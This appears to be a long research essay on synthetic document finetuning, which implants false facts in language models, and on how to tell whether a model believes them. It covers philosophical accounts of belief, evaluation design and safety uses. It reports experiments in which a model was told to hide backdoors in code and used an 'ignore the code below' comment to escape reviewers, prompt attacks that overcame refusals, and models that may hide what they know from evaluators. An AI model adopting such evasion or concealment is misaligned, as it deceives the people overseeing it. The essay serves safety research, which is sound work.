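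Fragmentation also suggests how finetuning could produce a split. Egan observes that new evidence often reaches some of a person's fragments and misses others. If it reached all of them equally, their differences would gradually disappear. Training on documents that use the cubic law might similarly change what the model draws on in calculations but not what it draws on in criticism. This would fit Apollo Research's finding that documents close to the intended task made models more likely to recall the fact during that task. A model might also fail to combine two facts because only one is available in the context where it has to draw the conclusion.

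Philosophers who accept fragments disagree about whether having a claim in one fragment is enough for belief. Stalnaker thought it was, according to Elga and Rayo, who quote his *Inquiry*. By that rule, the gravity model believes both the cubic law and the inverse square law. Elga and Rayo reject the rule and would attribute a belief to someone only if the person's access table predicts enough of the dispositions associated with that belief, which is close to Schwitzgebel's view. On their version, the gravity model can have fragments that explain its pattern of behavior and still be in between believing and not believing.

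### States that fall short of belief

The part of the split that looks like belief in the implanted fact might be something weaker. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) proposes one such state, alief. For example, she once flew to a meeting without her wallet and borrowed cash from a friend when she arrived. While explaining that she needed the money because she had left her wallet at home, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in.

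Gendler hadn't forgotten where the wallet was, since she was thinking about its absence at that moment. She attributes the search to an alief, a cluster of associated ideas, feelings and behaviour that something in the situation sets off directly. Beliefs guide action together with desires, but an alief triggers a routine even when the routine serves no purpose.

One way to test for that difference is to ask the cake model for an oven setting that will leave a cake underbaked in the usual time. If it believes that cakes bake at 450°F, it should suggest something lower, perhaps 400°F. If it believes the true figure of 350°F, it should suggest perhaps 300°F. If "cake" merely triggers "450°F", it may write 450°F regardless of the request.

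Some side effects of SDF look like mere association, such as a model's stray mentions of the ALS drug Relyvrio. The cubic law looks less like mere association, because the gravity model also uses it in estimates about other planetary systems, which requires working out how the law affects the answer. Gendler's aliefs also include feelings, and nobody knows whether language models have feelings.

Schwitzgebel doubts that we can separate belief from automatic response even in people. Our reflective judgements depend partly on habit, and our habits often respond to evidence, as when someone starts parking in a new place and soon walks there without thinking. Separating them is no easier in a language model, which produces both its considered criticism and its routine calculations by predicting tokens.

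Another candidate is acceptance, which in Stalnaker's sense means treating a claim as true, at least for some purpose. Every belief is an acceptance, but people can also accept what they know to be false. Norby's *Against fragmentation* gives an example close to one of Stalnaker's. Someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but you know which man he means, so you don't correct him and keep talking about "the man with the gold tooth".

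You would stop treating the detail as true if the purpose changed. If the police asked you to describe the thief, you would not mention a gold tooth. The slot model might similarly treat the fact as true because that is what the slot is for. An evaluator could test this by leaving the fact in place and changing the purpose, for instance by asking the model to check the slot's contents for errors before publication. If the model then corrected a false fact without new evidence, it had probably only accepted the fact. The slot model's low falsity counts under the Jacobian lens are only weak evidence against the possibility that it merely accepts the fact.

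### A different believer

A belief that the model seems to hold only partly might be held fully by something else. Smolin and Wilder distinguish three possible bearers of belief, citing recent work by Chalmers, by Beckmann and Butlin, and by Goldstein and Lederman. The first is the underlying model, and the second is an instance, which is the model together with the text of one conversation. The third, a persona, falls between these two. It is the model while it plays a certain character, and it can reappear in many conversations.

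This works best for the slot model. The model in general doesn't believe that honey spoils quickly, but an instance with that claim in its slot might. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a sentence in an agent's written memory can be one of its beliefs, which supports this reading because the slot functions much like written memory.

Attributing beliefs to personas suits the Qwen3 experiments, where we could say that the character holds the mistaken belief and the model knows it is false. But we shouldn't assume that a persona believes everything it says. Sturgeon and colleagues' less thoroughly trained historical characters, for instance, dropped most of their claims when challenged.

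The gravity model's split remains whether we treat the instance or the helpful assistant persona as the believer. The answer and the criticism of it come from the same conversation, so one instance produces both, and it does so as the same assistant. Nothing else about the assistant seems to change when it starts to criticise, so we have little reason to divide it into a "physicist" persona that believes the cubic law and a "critic" that doesn't.

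Egan raises a similar question about people. He can imagine one agent controlling a body by day and another by night, but finds it hard to say how much fragmentation it takes before there are two agents. A reasonable guide is how much of the model changes together. It makes sense to speak of another believer if a prompt alters the model's name, manner, aims and many of its opinions, but if the prompt changes only what the model says about the law of gravity, it is simpler to say that one believer has a divided view.

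An evaluator could measure this with Smolin and Wilder's method by estimating a degree of belief for each of many claims from a model's answers in one persona, then checking how well those estimates predict its answers in another. If the predictions failed across most subjects, that would be evidence for two believers, while failure on a single subject would suggest a split limited to that subject.

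### Can fragmentation excuse anything?

Explaining a contradiction by assigning its two sides to different fragments can seem too easy. Egan admits that if we can divide someone's contexts as finely as we like, we can find a set of fragments to fit any behaviour. The danger is greater with language models, because every prompt differs from every other. An evaluator who recorded 1,000 answers could give each prompt its own fragment, which would fit every answer but wouldn't help predict the next one.

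Norby thinks the problem can't be fixed. Fragmentation seems to replace the simple link between belief and action with the rule that if you believe something, you will act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing it is active. But a fragment being active just means that you are disposed to act as if its contents are true, so the rule amounts to "you act as if something is true when you are disposed to." Psychologists could make the rule informative by finding out what brings particular beliefs to mind. Norby thinks their findings would then explain people's actions on their own, and we could drop the fragments.

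He adds that a fragment is too weakly connected to behaviour to count as belief. If all we can say in general is that a believer acts on the claim in some circumstances, the same is true of someone who goes along with talk of a gold tooth or is pretending.

A defender can respond by limiting what counts as a fragment. Elga and Rayo suggest a balance. The situations in an access table should be specific enough to account for as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but general enough to keep the description systematic. For implanted facts, this suggests three conditions:

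1. **A stable trigger.** The evaluator can say in advance which contexts will bring the fact into use, without looking at the answers first.
2. **Internal coherence.** Within those contexts, the model uses the fact together with its obvious consequences. Elga and Rayo make a related assumption in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, where they require a local form of coherence but not knowledge of every logical consequence.
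3. **Better prediction.** Dividing the contexts predicts new answers better than attributing a single view to the model, by enough to justify the longer description.

These conditions partly answer the charge of triviality. A fragment is useful if one trigger governs many kinds of behaviour. If being in a calculating context predicts the model's equations, its code and its estimates about distant planets, we learn more than we would from a separate rule for each. An evaluator can also be wrong about a fragment, because the trigger may fail on the next prompt.

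A stable trigger, consistent answers and predictability do not resolve Norby's objection about pretence. The model told to pretend that honey spoils quickly had a stable trigger in its system prompt and gave consistent answers, which anyone who knew about the instruction could predict. To distinguish a fragment from a pretence, the evaluator must still find out whether the model's desires change with the context or only the information it draws on, for example by telling the model that any game is over or by changing the purpose of the task.

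### Which splits look like fragments

The gravity model is the best candidate. The kind of task determines which law it uses, and two teams found this split in different models. Treating calculation and criticism separately also predicts its answers much better than attributing either law to it everywhere. An evaluator could test the split on an untried task, such as teaching. If the split is real, the model should use the cubic law when it writes a solution for students to copy, but mark a student wrong for using it in homework.

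It is less certain that the implanted law meets the coherence criterion. The model does use the law in its estimates about other stars, but that is only one of the law's consequences. If the model calculated forces with the cubic law and then gave the usual length of the Martian year without noticing the conflict, it would have something closer to a changed formula than a second view of gravity.

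The coding model looks more like Ben, the driver who forgets that the bridge is closed. It doesn't rely on a contrary view of regulators while it writes code, so there is no inconsistency for a second fragment to explain. Egan gives the similar example of a friend whose television went off in a power cut, and who then went upstairs to check his email on a computer that needed the same electricity. Egan explains this by fragmentation, because the friend knew how computers work but didn't use that knowledge. For the coding model, though, a simple failure to recall the fact predicts as much as a separate coding fragment would.

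People who forget something usually recognise the mistake once they are reminded. An evaluator could test for this by asking the model, after it has finished its code, whether the code would satisfy EU regulators. If the model points out the missing error handling and adds it, it had the information but failed to retrieve it. If it repeats that regulators prefer defensive programming but sees no need to change code that clearly lacks it, it may have learned little more than to repeat the statement.

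The slot model meets most of the conditions, but it doesn't quite have a fragment in Lewis's sense. Lewis had both of his maps of Princeton stored in memory, whereas the slot model receives each fact from outside and loses it when the conversation ends. Training stored only a general readiness to trust the slot, and even that depended at first on how the slot presented the fact. The belief would belong to the instance if the model kept relying on the fact when the purpose of the task changed. If the model dropped the fact as soon as someone needed the truth, it would only have accepted the fact for the sake of the conversation.

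## Which criterion an evaluation should use

Evaluators should choose a criterion based on the decision they need to make, because different decisions depend on different parts of the model's behaviour. They may be choosing between two ways of implanting a fact, checking that a model is ready for an experiment, or worried that a capable model knows the truth and is hiding it. In most cases the dispositional criterion suits these needs best, applied as a belief profile that gives a separate belief rate for each kind of context, alongside the same rates for suitable controls.

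### An invented belief profile

Suppose an evaluator implants a fact and gets the results below. The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles what researchers have found for egregious facts.

| Context | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.95 |
| Practical task | 0.80 |
| Fermi estimate | 0.70 |
| Question after a warning about false training | 0.60 |
| Critique of a text that states the fact | 0.10 |

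The mean of the five rates is 0.63 and the minimum is 0.10. Whether either number is useful depends on what the model will do.

| Intended use | Most relevant rate | If the evaluator reports the mean | If the evaluator reports the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about the subject | 0.95 | Too low | Far too low |
| Practical work in which nobody questions the fact | 0.80 | Too low | Far too low |
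| Rough estimates that depend on the fact indirectly | 0.70 | Slightly too low | Far too low |
| Work after someone has mentioned false training | 0.60 | About right, by luck | Far too low |
| Reviewing documents that state the fact | 0.10 | Six times too high | Right |

The direct-question rate of 0.95 is right for the first use and too high for all the others. It is also the easiest to collect. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* reports that Apollo Research's models often recalled facts well but then did not use them in tasks, which is a reason not to rely on this rate.

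Most real uses mix contexts. If a share *w*_c of the occasions on which the fact matters falls in context *c*, and the belief rate there is *r*_c, then

expected rate = Σ_c *w*_c · *r*_c

The plain mean gives each of the five contexts a weight of 0.2, which amounts to assuming that the fact comes up in critiques a fifth of the time. For an agent that encounters the fact in practical tasks 90% of the time and in critiques 10% of the time, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.73. With an even split, it is 0.45.

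The mean also depends on which tests the evaluator runs. Even with the same model, adding a second kind of direct question, also at 0.95, would raise it to 0.68, and leaving out the critique would raise it to 0.76. Extra tests can lower the minimum but never raise it. Chance also tends to lower it. If the true rate were 0.80 in all five contexts and the evaluator asked 20 questions in each, the lowest measured rate would average about 0.70.

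The minimum is most useful when a single lapse would ruin the experiment. Even then, the evaluator needs to know how often the worst context will come up.

### Four ways to report the result

A single behavioural score is easy to measure and compare. A developer who has trained 20 versions of a model on different documents needs one scale to rank them, and a single score works as long as the versions fail in similar ways.

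A ranking of models can depend on which test is used. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found an extreme case while studying how readily models give way to users. They had a model answer a moral question, added one line of pushback and asked again, then compared the result with an otherwise identical conversation without that line. The user either stated the opposite opinion or challenged the answer without offering another. The rankings of ten models agreed closely across different opinion lines, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, and across different polite challenges, at 0.88. But the average correlation between rankings under opinion lines and rankings under challenges was −0.01.

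Which of two models gives way more easily can depend on what the user says. A fairly confident opinion made GPT-5 mini change its answer 38.1 percentage points more often than no pushback did, while a mild challenge added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the confident opinion added 13.1 points and the mild challenge 21.7. Huang and Zhang recommend reporting a profile instead of one score. The same problem arises with implanted facts, because prompting and SDF do about equally well on tests of generality but very differently under challenge.

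A dispositional profile avoids this by reporting a separate rate for each context. Someone planning a coding experiment can look up the rate for practical tasks, and someone planning a review can look up the rate for critiques. Readers with different views of belief can also apply their own criterion to the same results. The main drawback is the number of measurements. Testing one implanted model and four controls in five contexts produces 25 rates, which at 40 questions each requires judging 1,000 responses. Each rate would still have a standard error of up to 0.08, so small differences between contexts could be due to chance. A profile also leaves out any context that nobody thought to test.

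An interpretationist model fit is best at predicting behaviour in untested contexts. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict others, including answers to kinds of prompt that were new to the fitted model. Once an evaluator has checked that the method works, it can require very few questions. For their best models, asking for one numerical probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. But they studied yes-or-no questions about uncertain cases, not implanted facts, and weaker models' stated probabilities were much less informative. A single number is also most likely to fail when a fact is only partly implanted. In the invented profile, a probability stated in reply to a direct question would be little help in predicting the critique. The model fit is therefore best for evaluators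 who have many facts and want to generalise across them, and it is excessive for one fact in one planned experiment.

The fourth option adds representational checks to the profile. They are most valuable when good behaviour is weak evidence, either because training rewarded it or because the model has a reason to mislead the evaluator. A probe can then give grounds for suspicion before the model does anything wrong. However, the checks require a probe that has already worked on clear cases and access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack. The evaluator should also decide beforehand what to do if the probe and the behaviour disagree. Standard probes have classified prompted facts as true even though the models soon abandoned them, so a favourable probe result shouldn't outweigh a failed behavioural test. An unfavourable result is a good reason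 to run more behavioural tests.

### Whether to drop the word "belief"

Some evaluators may prefer not to mention belief at all. If an experiment only needs the model to act on a fact while it writes code, they can report, for example, that it did so in 80% of coding tasks. People who disagree about what belief is can all accept that report. Sutradhar and Roger partly take this approach. They do say that a model believes a fact, but they mean that it behaves as if it does. For facts about the model's own situation, they say only whether its behaviour changed, because the model might just be going along with the prompt.

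Reporting how often a model uses an implanted fact, without saying whether the model believes it, is a good policy, but a rate of 80% on coding tasks applies only to tasks like those in the test. To say that the model believes the fact is to predict that it will also use the fact elsewhere. That prediction may be wrong, but without one the evaluator couldn't justify using the model for anything new.

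The other drawback concerns deception. A model that tells a user to bake a cake at 450°F is lying only if it believes the temperature is wrong. Smolin and Wilder point out that researchers define deception in terms of a model's beliefs, and that MASK, a test of lying, assumes that evaluators can find out what a model believes. Anyone who implants a fact to see whether a model will lie about it therefore needs some account of belief.

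A reasonable compromise is to report the behaviour first and attribute belief only for a stated range of tasks. For the invented profile, the evaluator could write that the model treats the fact as true when it answers questions and does practical work, but usually rejects it in critiques.

### Controls

The rates in a profile mean little without something to compare them with. An evaluator should run the same tests on at least four controls:

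- **The original model.** Its score shows how often the questions produce the false version without any implanting. If it already gives the false version 70% of the time, a rate of 80% after training is a small effect.
- **The original model, told to pretend.** If it scores as high as the implanted model, the test can't separate belief from pretence. The honey experiment shows how well a pretending model can do, so the evaluator should use the most insistent instruction available.
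- **True facts implanted in the same way.** These show what the training does to any fact, whether true or false.
- **Genuine facts of similar obscurity.** These show how the model treats what it learned in pretraining.

The third control matters because models may have more trouble using a newly taught fact than recalling it, whether the fact is true or false. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models stayed accurate when they recalled or paraphrased newly taught facts, but were less reliable on questions that required applying a fact or combining it with others. If implanted true facts also scored 0.80 on practical tasks, the false fact's score of 0.80 in the invented profile would not be evidence that the model doubted it.

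Slocum and colleagues implanted true facts as a control for their adversarial probes, and they used a similar comparison when they asked models to name something false from their recent training. Models trained without the masked tag and web pages sometimes named the implanted fact, but they mentioned it about as often when asked for something *true* from recent training. The fact came to mind easily in both cases, so naming it as false doesn't show that the models knew it was false.

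Tests that apply pressure should also be compared with the same conversation without the pressure, because models sometimes change their answers when merely asked again. In some of Huang and Zhang's arithmetic tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time. An evaluator who attributed every change to the warning or the argument would underestimate how firmly the model held the fact.

To match genuine facts for obscurity, the evaluator can choose ones that the original model believes as confidently as the true version of the implanted fact. This comparison could change how we interpret the worst result in the invented profile, the implanted fact's 10% survival rate under critique. That rate is a serious failure if comparable genuine facts survive 80% of the time. But if they survive only 15% of the time, the test makes the model reject nearly everything, and the implanted fact does almost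 as well as a genuine one.

### How steadily models hold genuine knowledge

The second possibility is realistic, because models often give up things they know. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) instructed seven models to write short arguments for wrong answers to exam questions. Each model then answered the same questions normally in a new session. When a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it its own argument for a wrong answer, without saying where the argument came from, and asked again.

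Llama 3.3 70B, the model in most of Slocum and colleagues' experiments, abandoned 75.8% of its correct answers. Even a one-sentence argument produced a rate of 76.6%. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and the full range was 17.5% to 97.3%. Llama's rate rose to 80.4% when the researchers told it that it had written the argument itself, so an evaluator should describe an argument's author the same way for implanted and genuine facts.

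If an implanted fact in Llama survived half of such challenges, an evaluator might call it a shallow belief, even though only about a quarter of the model's correct exam answers survived. An implanted fact can also be too firm. SDF models kept most implanted facts through four turns of debate, which may mean that training on tens of thousands of documents makes a fact harder to dislodge than ordinary knowledge. Nikeghbal and colleagues used different questions and arguments, and their rates varied from 20.9% to 80.8% between subjects, so the two results aren't directly comparable. To settle the matter, an evaluator would need to run the same debate on both kinds of fact.

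Giving way under pushback is also poor evidence that a model has remembered the truth, because a model that yields to any pushback will also abandon an implanted falsehood. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that one Qwen model and one Llama model abandoned correct answers under pushback 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When their first answer was wrong, the same pushback led them to the correct one in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases. Part of the difference arises because there are many wrong answers and only one right one, but these models were still mostly not using the pushback to work out what was true.

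Genuine knowledge also varies with the form of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 simple facts, such as countries' capitals, through 105 saved stages in the training of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. If the model kept each fact in one place, it should have been able to retrieve a fact in a second format once it could retrieve it in the first and was competent at the second. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, it couldn't do so by the expected stage. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%.

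These are delays during training, so they don't mean that the finished model failed in half of its formats. But the finished 7B model still depended somewhat on format. Particular pairings of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variation in the probability it assigned to the right answer, beyond the separate effects of fact and format. Elhelo and colleagues also found that knowledge carried over less well from formats such as multiple choice (3% to 42%) than from formats where the model had to produce the answer (40% to 90%), excluding true-or-false as a target format. Multiple-choice scores are therefore a weak basis for predicting what a model will do in open-ended work.

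Some unevenness between contexts is therefore normal, and an evaluator shouldn't count it against an implanted fact. In the gravity case, however, the model calls the cubic law false when it criticises a text, which is more than a failure to retrieve it. To treat that as normal, an evaluator would need to find that the model uses genuine facts in one context and denies them in another about as often as it does with the cubic law.

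### Fabien Roger's held-out test

Most of these tests assume that the model isn't trying to fool the evaluator. Fabien Roger, who worked on both the original SDF experiments and the prompt-conditioned version, doubts that behavioural tests would be reliable with powerful models that understand their situation. He has proposed a stricter one:

1. Implant 100 false facts in a model.
2. Use 50 of them to train the model to tell true facts from false ones.
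3. See whether it can now do so for the other 50.

If a model can identify the implanted falsehoods after a little training on similar examples, it had kept some means of identifying them, whatever its earlier answers. Roger expects such training to be a very efficient way to elicit a model's full ability, which would make the knowledge difficult to conceal. He thought the models in the first SDF experiments would not meet this standard.

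The test builds on his earlier work on unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. One of them trained the model on incorrect answers, which makes it a crude relative of implanting false facts. They then retrained the model on the correct answers to four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, using this measure:

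recovery rate = (accuracy of the altered model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods when the facts came from pretraining. Most of the information had stayed in the weights, but the model no longer used it. Training on incorrect answers uses much less material than SDF, so the result may not hold for facts that SDF implants.

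The facts in such a test have to be independent, because otherwise the retraining would teach the model the answers instead of uncovering them. For example, learning the year one organisation was founded shouldn't help the model guess the year of another event. Two implanted facts about gravity and planetary orbits would not be independent. As with the adversarial probes, the training set also needs implanted true facts as a control.

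Slocum and colleagues also train their adversarial probes on some facts and test them on others, but this test is easier for an implanted fact to pass than Roger's. A probe leaves the model unchanged and looks for one direction in the activations of one layer. Roger's training can change the weights, so it can exploit differences that a single direction would miss. Deeb and Roger note that probes did poorly on models altered by one unlearning method, even though other researchers could still extract the hidden knowledge with carefully designed prompts. The plausible SDF facts that the adversarial probes did not detect might therefore still fail Roger's test, and the facts that the probes detected would probably fail it too.

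Roger's test requires the model to be unable to separate implanted falsehoods from truths even with training, which is more than belief requires. Someone who believes 100 urban legends might, after learning that 50 of them are false, recognise the rest by their style, but she had believed them all until then. A model that fails the test could likewise have believed the implanted facts. The test's requirement makes sense when a model might be concealing what it knows and the consequences would be serious, but it is excessive for an experiment in which the model only has to act on the fact for a few minutes.

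The test is also expensive, since the documents would cost about $80 per fact, or $8,000 for 100 facts. Fifty held-out facts would still be a fairly small sample. A model that guessed between a true and a false version of each fact would get 32 or more right about 3% of the time.

### Model judges and discarded answers

Most belief rates depend on another language model that reads each answer and labels it. The judge in Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, which follows Slocum and colleagues' design, receives unlabeled descriptions of the true world and the false world. It then labels each answer as matching one of the two worlds or as "ambiguous". Hiding which world is true is a sensible precaution, although a capable judge will often identify it anyway.

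Slocum and colleagues left ambiguous answers out of their scores. Suppose 40 of 100 answers fit the implanted fact, 10 fit the truth and 50 are ambiguous. Leaving out the ambiguous answers gives a belief rate of 40/50 = 0.80, although the model clearly used the fact in only 40% of its answers. The true rate could be from 0.40 to 0.90, depending on what the ambiguous answers reflected.

Discarding ambiguous answers is a particular problem for partial implantation, because it removes some of the best evidence that the implantation was incomplete. The judge must label an answer ambiguous if substantial parts of it fit both worlds. A model that holds a fact only in part could easily produce such answers, for example by recommending 450°F in the recipe and 350°F in the notes.

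Other studies lose data in similar ways. Smolin and Wilder kept only cases where they could read all 16 of a model's answers, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. Huang and Zhang also excluded invalid replies, but for the fixed answer formats they checked that their main effects kept the same direction under the worst assumptions about the missing replies. Evaluators of implanted facts could do the same by reporting all three labels and the range of possible belief rates.

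Judges also make mistakes. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's published examples, the prompt falsely claims that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015. The user then asks how many years apart Facebook and Python were launched, "based on this account". The model's reasoning attributes the 2015 date to "the given account", but the judge still labeled the answer as belief expressed without reference to the prompt. The question invited the model to rely on the account, so the answer would have been weak evidence of belief under either label. People should check a sample of the questions as well as the labels. It also helps to run the same judge on the controls, because some of its errors will affect every model equally.

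### When a measure becomes a target

A belief rate is most informative when nobody has trained the model to raise it. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward a model for acting on false facts without mentioning the prompt, which was almost exactly their main measure of belief. The model's score on that measure rose, even for claims from public datasets that the training hadn't used. But the model did slightly worse than before on questions that took the true version for granted. When training raises a model's score on the measure it rewards but not on a related one, the model may have learned to pass the test without believing the facts.

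Researchers can cause a milder form of this problem without rewarding the model. Slocum and colleagues refined their version of SDF by repeatedly testing it on Llama 3 70B, which later had the highest scores of the open models they compared. They couldn't tell whether facts are easier to implant in that model or they had adapted the method to it. Each time a researcher keeps the documents or the prompt that scored best, the score becomes a slightly less reliable measure of anything else.

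The usual protection is to set some tests aside until development is over. For the invented profile, a developer might try to raise the rate of 0.10 by adding documents in which critics examine the fact and endorse it. The critique score would probably rise, but it would no longer show how the model handles scrutiny in general. To measure that, the evaluator would need a form of scrutiny that the documents didn't cover, such as asking the model to mark a student's homework.

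## What partial implantation means for safety uses

Safety researchers implant facts for several purposes, which differ in the contexts where the model must treat the fact as true. A model that fails to do so in some contexts can still be suitable for one purpose but useless for another.

| Use | What the fact must do | What a gap in some contexts means |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Guide the model when it has a chance to misbehave | Good behaviour may only show that the fact was inactive |
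| False information about monitoring | Make the model less sure that it can escape notice | Nothing deters the model wherever the gap is |
| Overwriting hazardous knowledge | Replace the truth in every context an attacker can reach | An attacker can look for the gap |
| Model organism | Produce the intended flaw where auditors look for it | Auditors may be searching for a flaw that isn't there |
| Test of a lie detector | Be what the model believes as it speaks | The evaluator mistakes honest statements for lies, or lies for honest statements |
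| Teaching a model its values | Guide behaviour in situations the documents never describe | The model can recite the values without acting on them |

### Honeypots

A honeypot is a staged opportunity to misbehave, and an implanted fact can serve as the bait. Wang and colleagues built a simple one for a coding assistant by implanting the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the code below". They gave the model a system prompt telling it to hide a backdoor, a secret way into the program, in whatever code a user requested. The model almost always tried to hide one, and sometimes added an "ignore" comment. In principle, a developer could search for such comments instead of checking every line for backdoors.

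The model acted on the implanted fact even though it scored close to zero on Generative Distinguish, the test that shows it both the true and the false account. An evaluator who required a high score would have rejected a honeypot that worked. The model only had to recall the fact while looking for a way to hide something, and nothing in that situation prompted it to check whether reviewers really behave that way.

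Putting the claim in the system prompt also worked, so SDF wasn't necessary for this result. Wang and colleagues think SDF would matter more in realistic settings, where a model might ignore a statement in its prompt that it doesn't believe. Their model was also following an explicit instruction to misbehave. A model with hidden aims might think harder before taking a risk, and implausible implanted facts are the least likely to hold up under scrutiny.

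A honeypot that catches nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the implanted fact is active, meaning that the model draws on it, with probability 0.3. Suppose also that a misaligned model misbehaves with probability 0.5 when the fact is active and behaves well when it is inactive. A single test then catches the misaligned model with probability 0.15. How much we can conclude when a honeypot catches nothing depends heavily on what determines whether the fact is active.

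| When the fact becomes active | Calculation | Probability of 20 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separately in each run | (1 − 0.3 × 0.5)²⁰ | 0.04 |
| Separately in each of ten contexts, with two runs in each | (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5²)¹⁰ | 0.08 |
| Once for all 20 runs | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5²⁰ | 0.70 |

If activation varies by run, a misaligned model would rarely produce 20 clean runs, so such a result is good evidence against misalignment. If the context fixes activation once for all runs, a misaligned model would probably produce 20 clean runs, and its probability of producing even 20,000 would be 0.70. For an evaluator who initially puts the probability of misalignment at 10% and assumes that a well-behaved model never takes the bait, 20 clean runs should lower that probability to 0.4% in the first case but only to about 7% in the second.

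The last case is realistic because whether a model uses an implanted fact often depends on the kind of task, as with the gravity model. Repeating one scenario therefore adds little. Spreading the runs over ten contexts helps a lot, but only if the fact can be active in one and inactive in another. If the model never uses the fact when writing code, ten coding tasks count as one context.

Evaluators can estimate how often the fact is active by running the same scenario with a model they know will try to misbehave. Wang and colleagues created this condition with a prompt telling their model to insert backdoors. The model nearly always tried, so the share of its answers with an "ignore" comment is a rough lower limit on how often the fact was active. The estimate may be too high for a model without such a prompt, because the prompt also told the model to think about how to avoid detection, which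 probably made the fact more likely to be active.

Sutradhar and Roger hoped that a model that accepts any fact in its prompt would let auditors try many baits without training a new model for each. In their first trials, they used the marked slot to influence whether the model thought it was being tested. The slot did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt or rewriting the scenario. They attribute this to the model's small size, since small models often act as if they believe an ordinary honeypot prompt.

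### False information about monitoring

A developer could also tell an untrusted model that its monitoring is stricter than it really is. Wang and colleagues point out that the model doesn't have to believe this outright, and that making it less certain about its situation is enough.

Suppose a model would try to steal data only if it put the chance of getting caught below 20%. Raising its estimate from 5% to 30% would stop it, even though it would still expect to get away with the theft. But partial implantation can also mean that the estimate varies with context. A model might put the chance at 90% when someone asks about security and at 5% when it is deep in a long task. Its average estimate would look reassuring, but it would still steal the data during the long task. The evaluator therefore has to measure the estimate in the settings where the model could do damage.

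### Overwriting hazardous knowledge

Wang and colleagues tested SDF as a form of unlearning by teaching Claude 3.5 Haiku false information about four dangerous subjects, including how to make an illegal drug. The finetuned model still refused direct requests for help. When they used a very long prompt designed to overcome its refusals, the model almost always gave the false information instead of the true information.

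A second attack, which automatically searches for text that defeats a model's refusals, failed on the original model but worked on the finetuned one. All the harmful information the finetuned model then gave was false. Its score on a standard test of refusing harmful requests also dropped, from 0.96 to 0.90. SDF seems to have made the model slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests, but made its harmful answers much less useful. The model's general abilities hardly changed, and its score on college chemistry did not fall.

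The demonstration is encouraging, but it tested only a few ways of asking. That matters less for a honeypot, which needs the model to treat the implanted fact as true only in a context the designers choose. Unlearning needs this in every context, because an attacker can choose how to ask. The average belief rate is therefore a poor measure of safety for unlearning. If a model gives the false version in 99 kinds of conversation and the true one in the hundredth, an attacker who finds the hundredth still gets the true information.

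Even an attacker who has extracted the true answer may also have received a false one and not know which is right, and a wrong choice could waste weeks. This is a benefit of overwriting knowledge instead of only suppressing it. But a model with a split like the gravity model's might pick out the true answer when the attacker shows it both.

Wang and colleagues leave open whether users could recover the truth by comparing a model's answers, and whether a model with access to tools would still provide real help. A model that can search the web may find the correct information there. An attacker who can retrain the model might also recover it, since Deeb and Roger recovered most of the supposedly missing knowledge that way after other kinds of unlearning. Overwriting makes misuse harder, but developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

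### Model organisms

In an auditing game, one team trains a model organism to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to discover it. If the flaw depends on an implanted fact, the fact has to affect the model's behaviour wherever the auditors look. Otherwise they may find nothing because the flaw is absent from the behaviour they examine, and their method will seem worse than it is.

An implanted fact can also be too easy to find. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted fact, probably because the synthetic documents present it as unexpected. A second model that knew nothing about the fact could also help the first identify it in a four-turn conversation. When an audit succeeds in these ways, we learn little about how to find a flaw that arose by accident.

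Slocum and colleagues advise researchers to try simple tricks of this kind before handing a model organism to auditors, and to stop the model that writes the documents from calling the fact surprising. The masked tag and added web pages also help, but they can also stop the organism from using the fact in tasks where it is relevant. Builders therefore have to check that the fact affects the relevant behaviour and that the organism doesn't bring it up needlessly.

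### Tests of lie detectors

A lie detector for AI is meant to catch a model deceiving its users or developers, and may do so by reading the model's activations. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that the field doesn't yet have enough such examples. The paper is about strategic deception, a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. Whether a statement is deceptive in this sense depends on what the model believes and wants.

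Some behaviour misleads people without any attempt to mislead them. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has got it outside before. Likewise, a model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be acting from habit, without aiming to mislead her.

Role-play causes a second problem. In one example from the lying test MASK, the system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a scene. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but a model that thinks the president is a fictional character may not be trying to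 deceive anyone.

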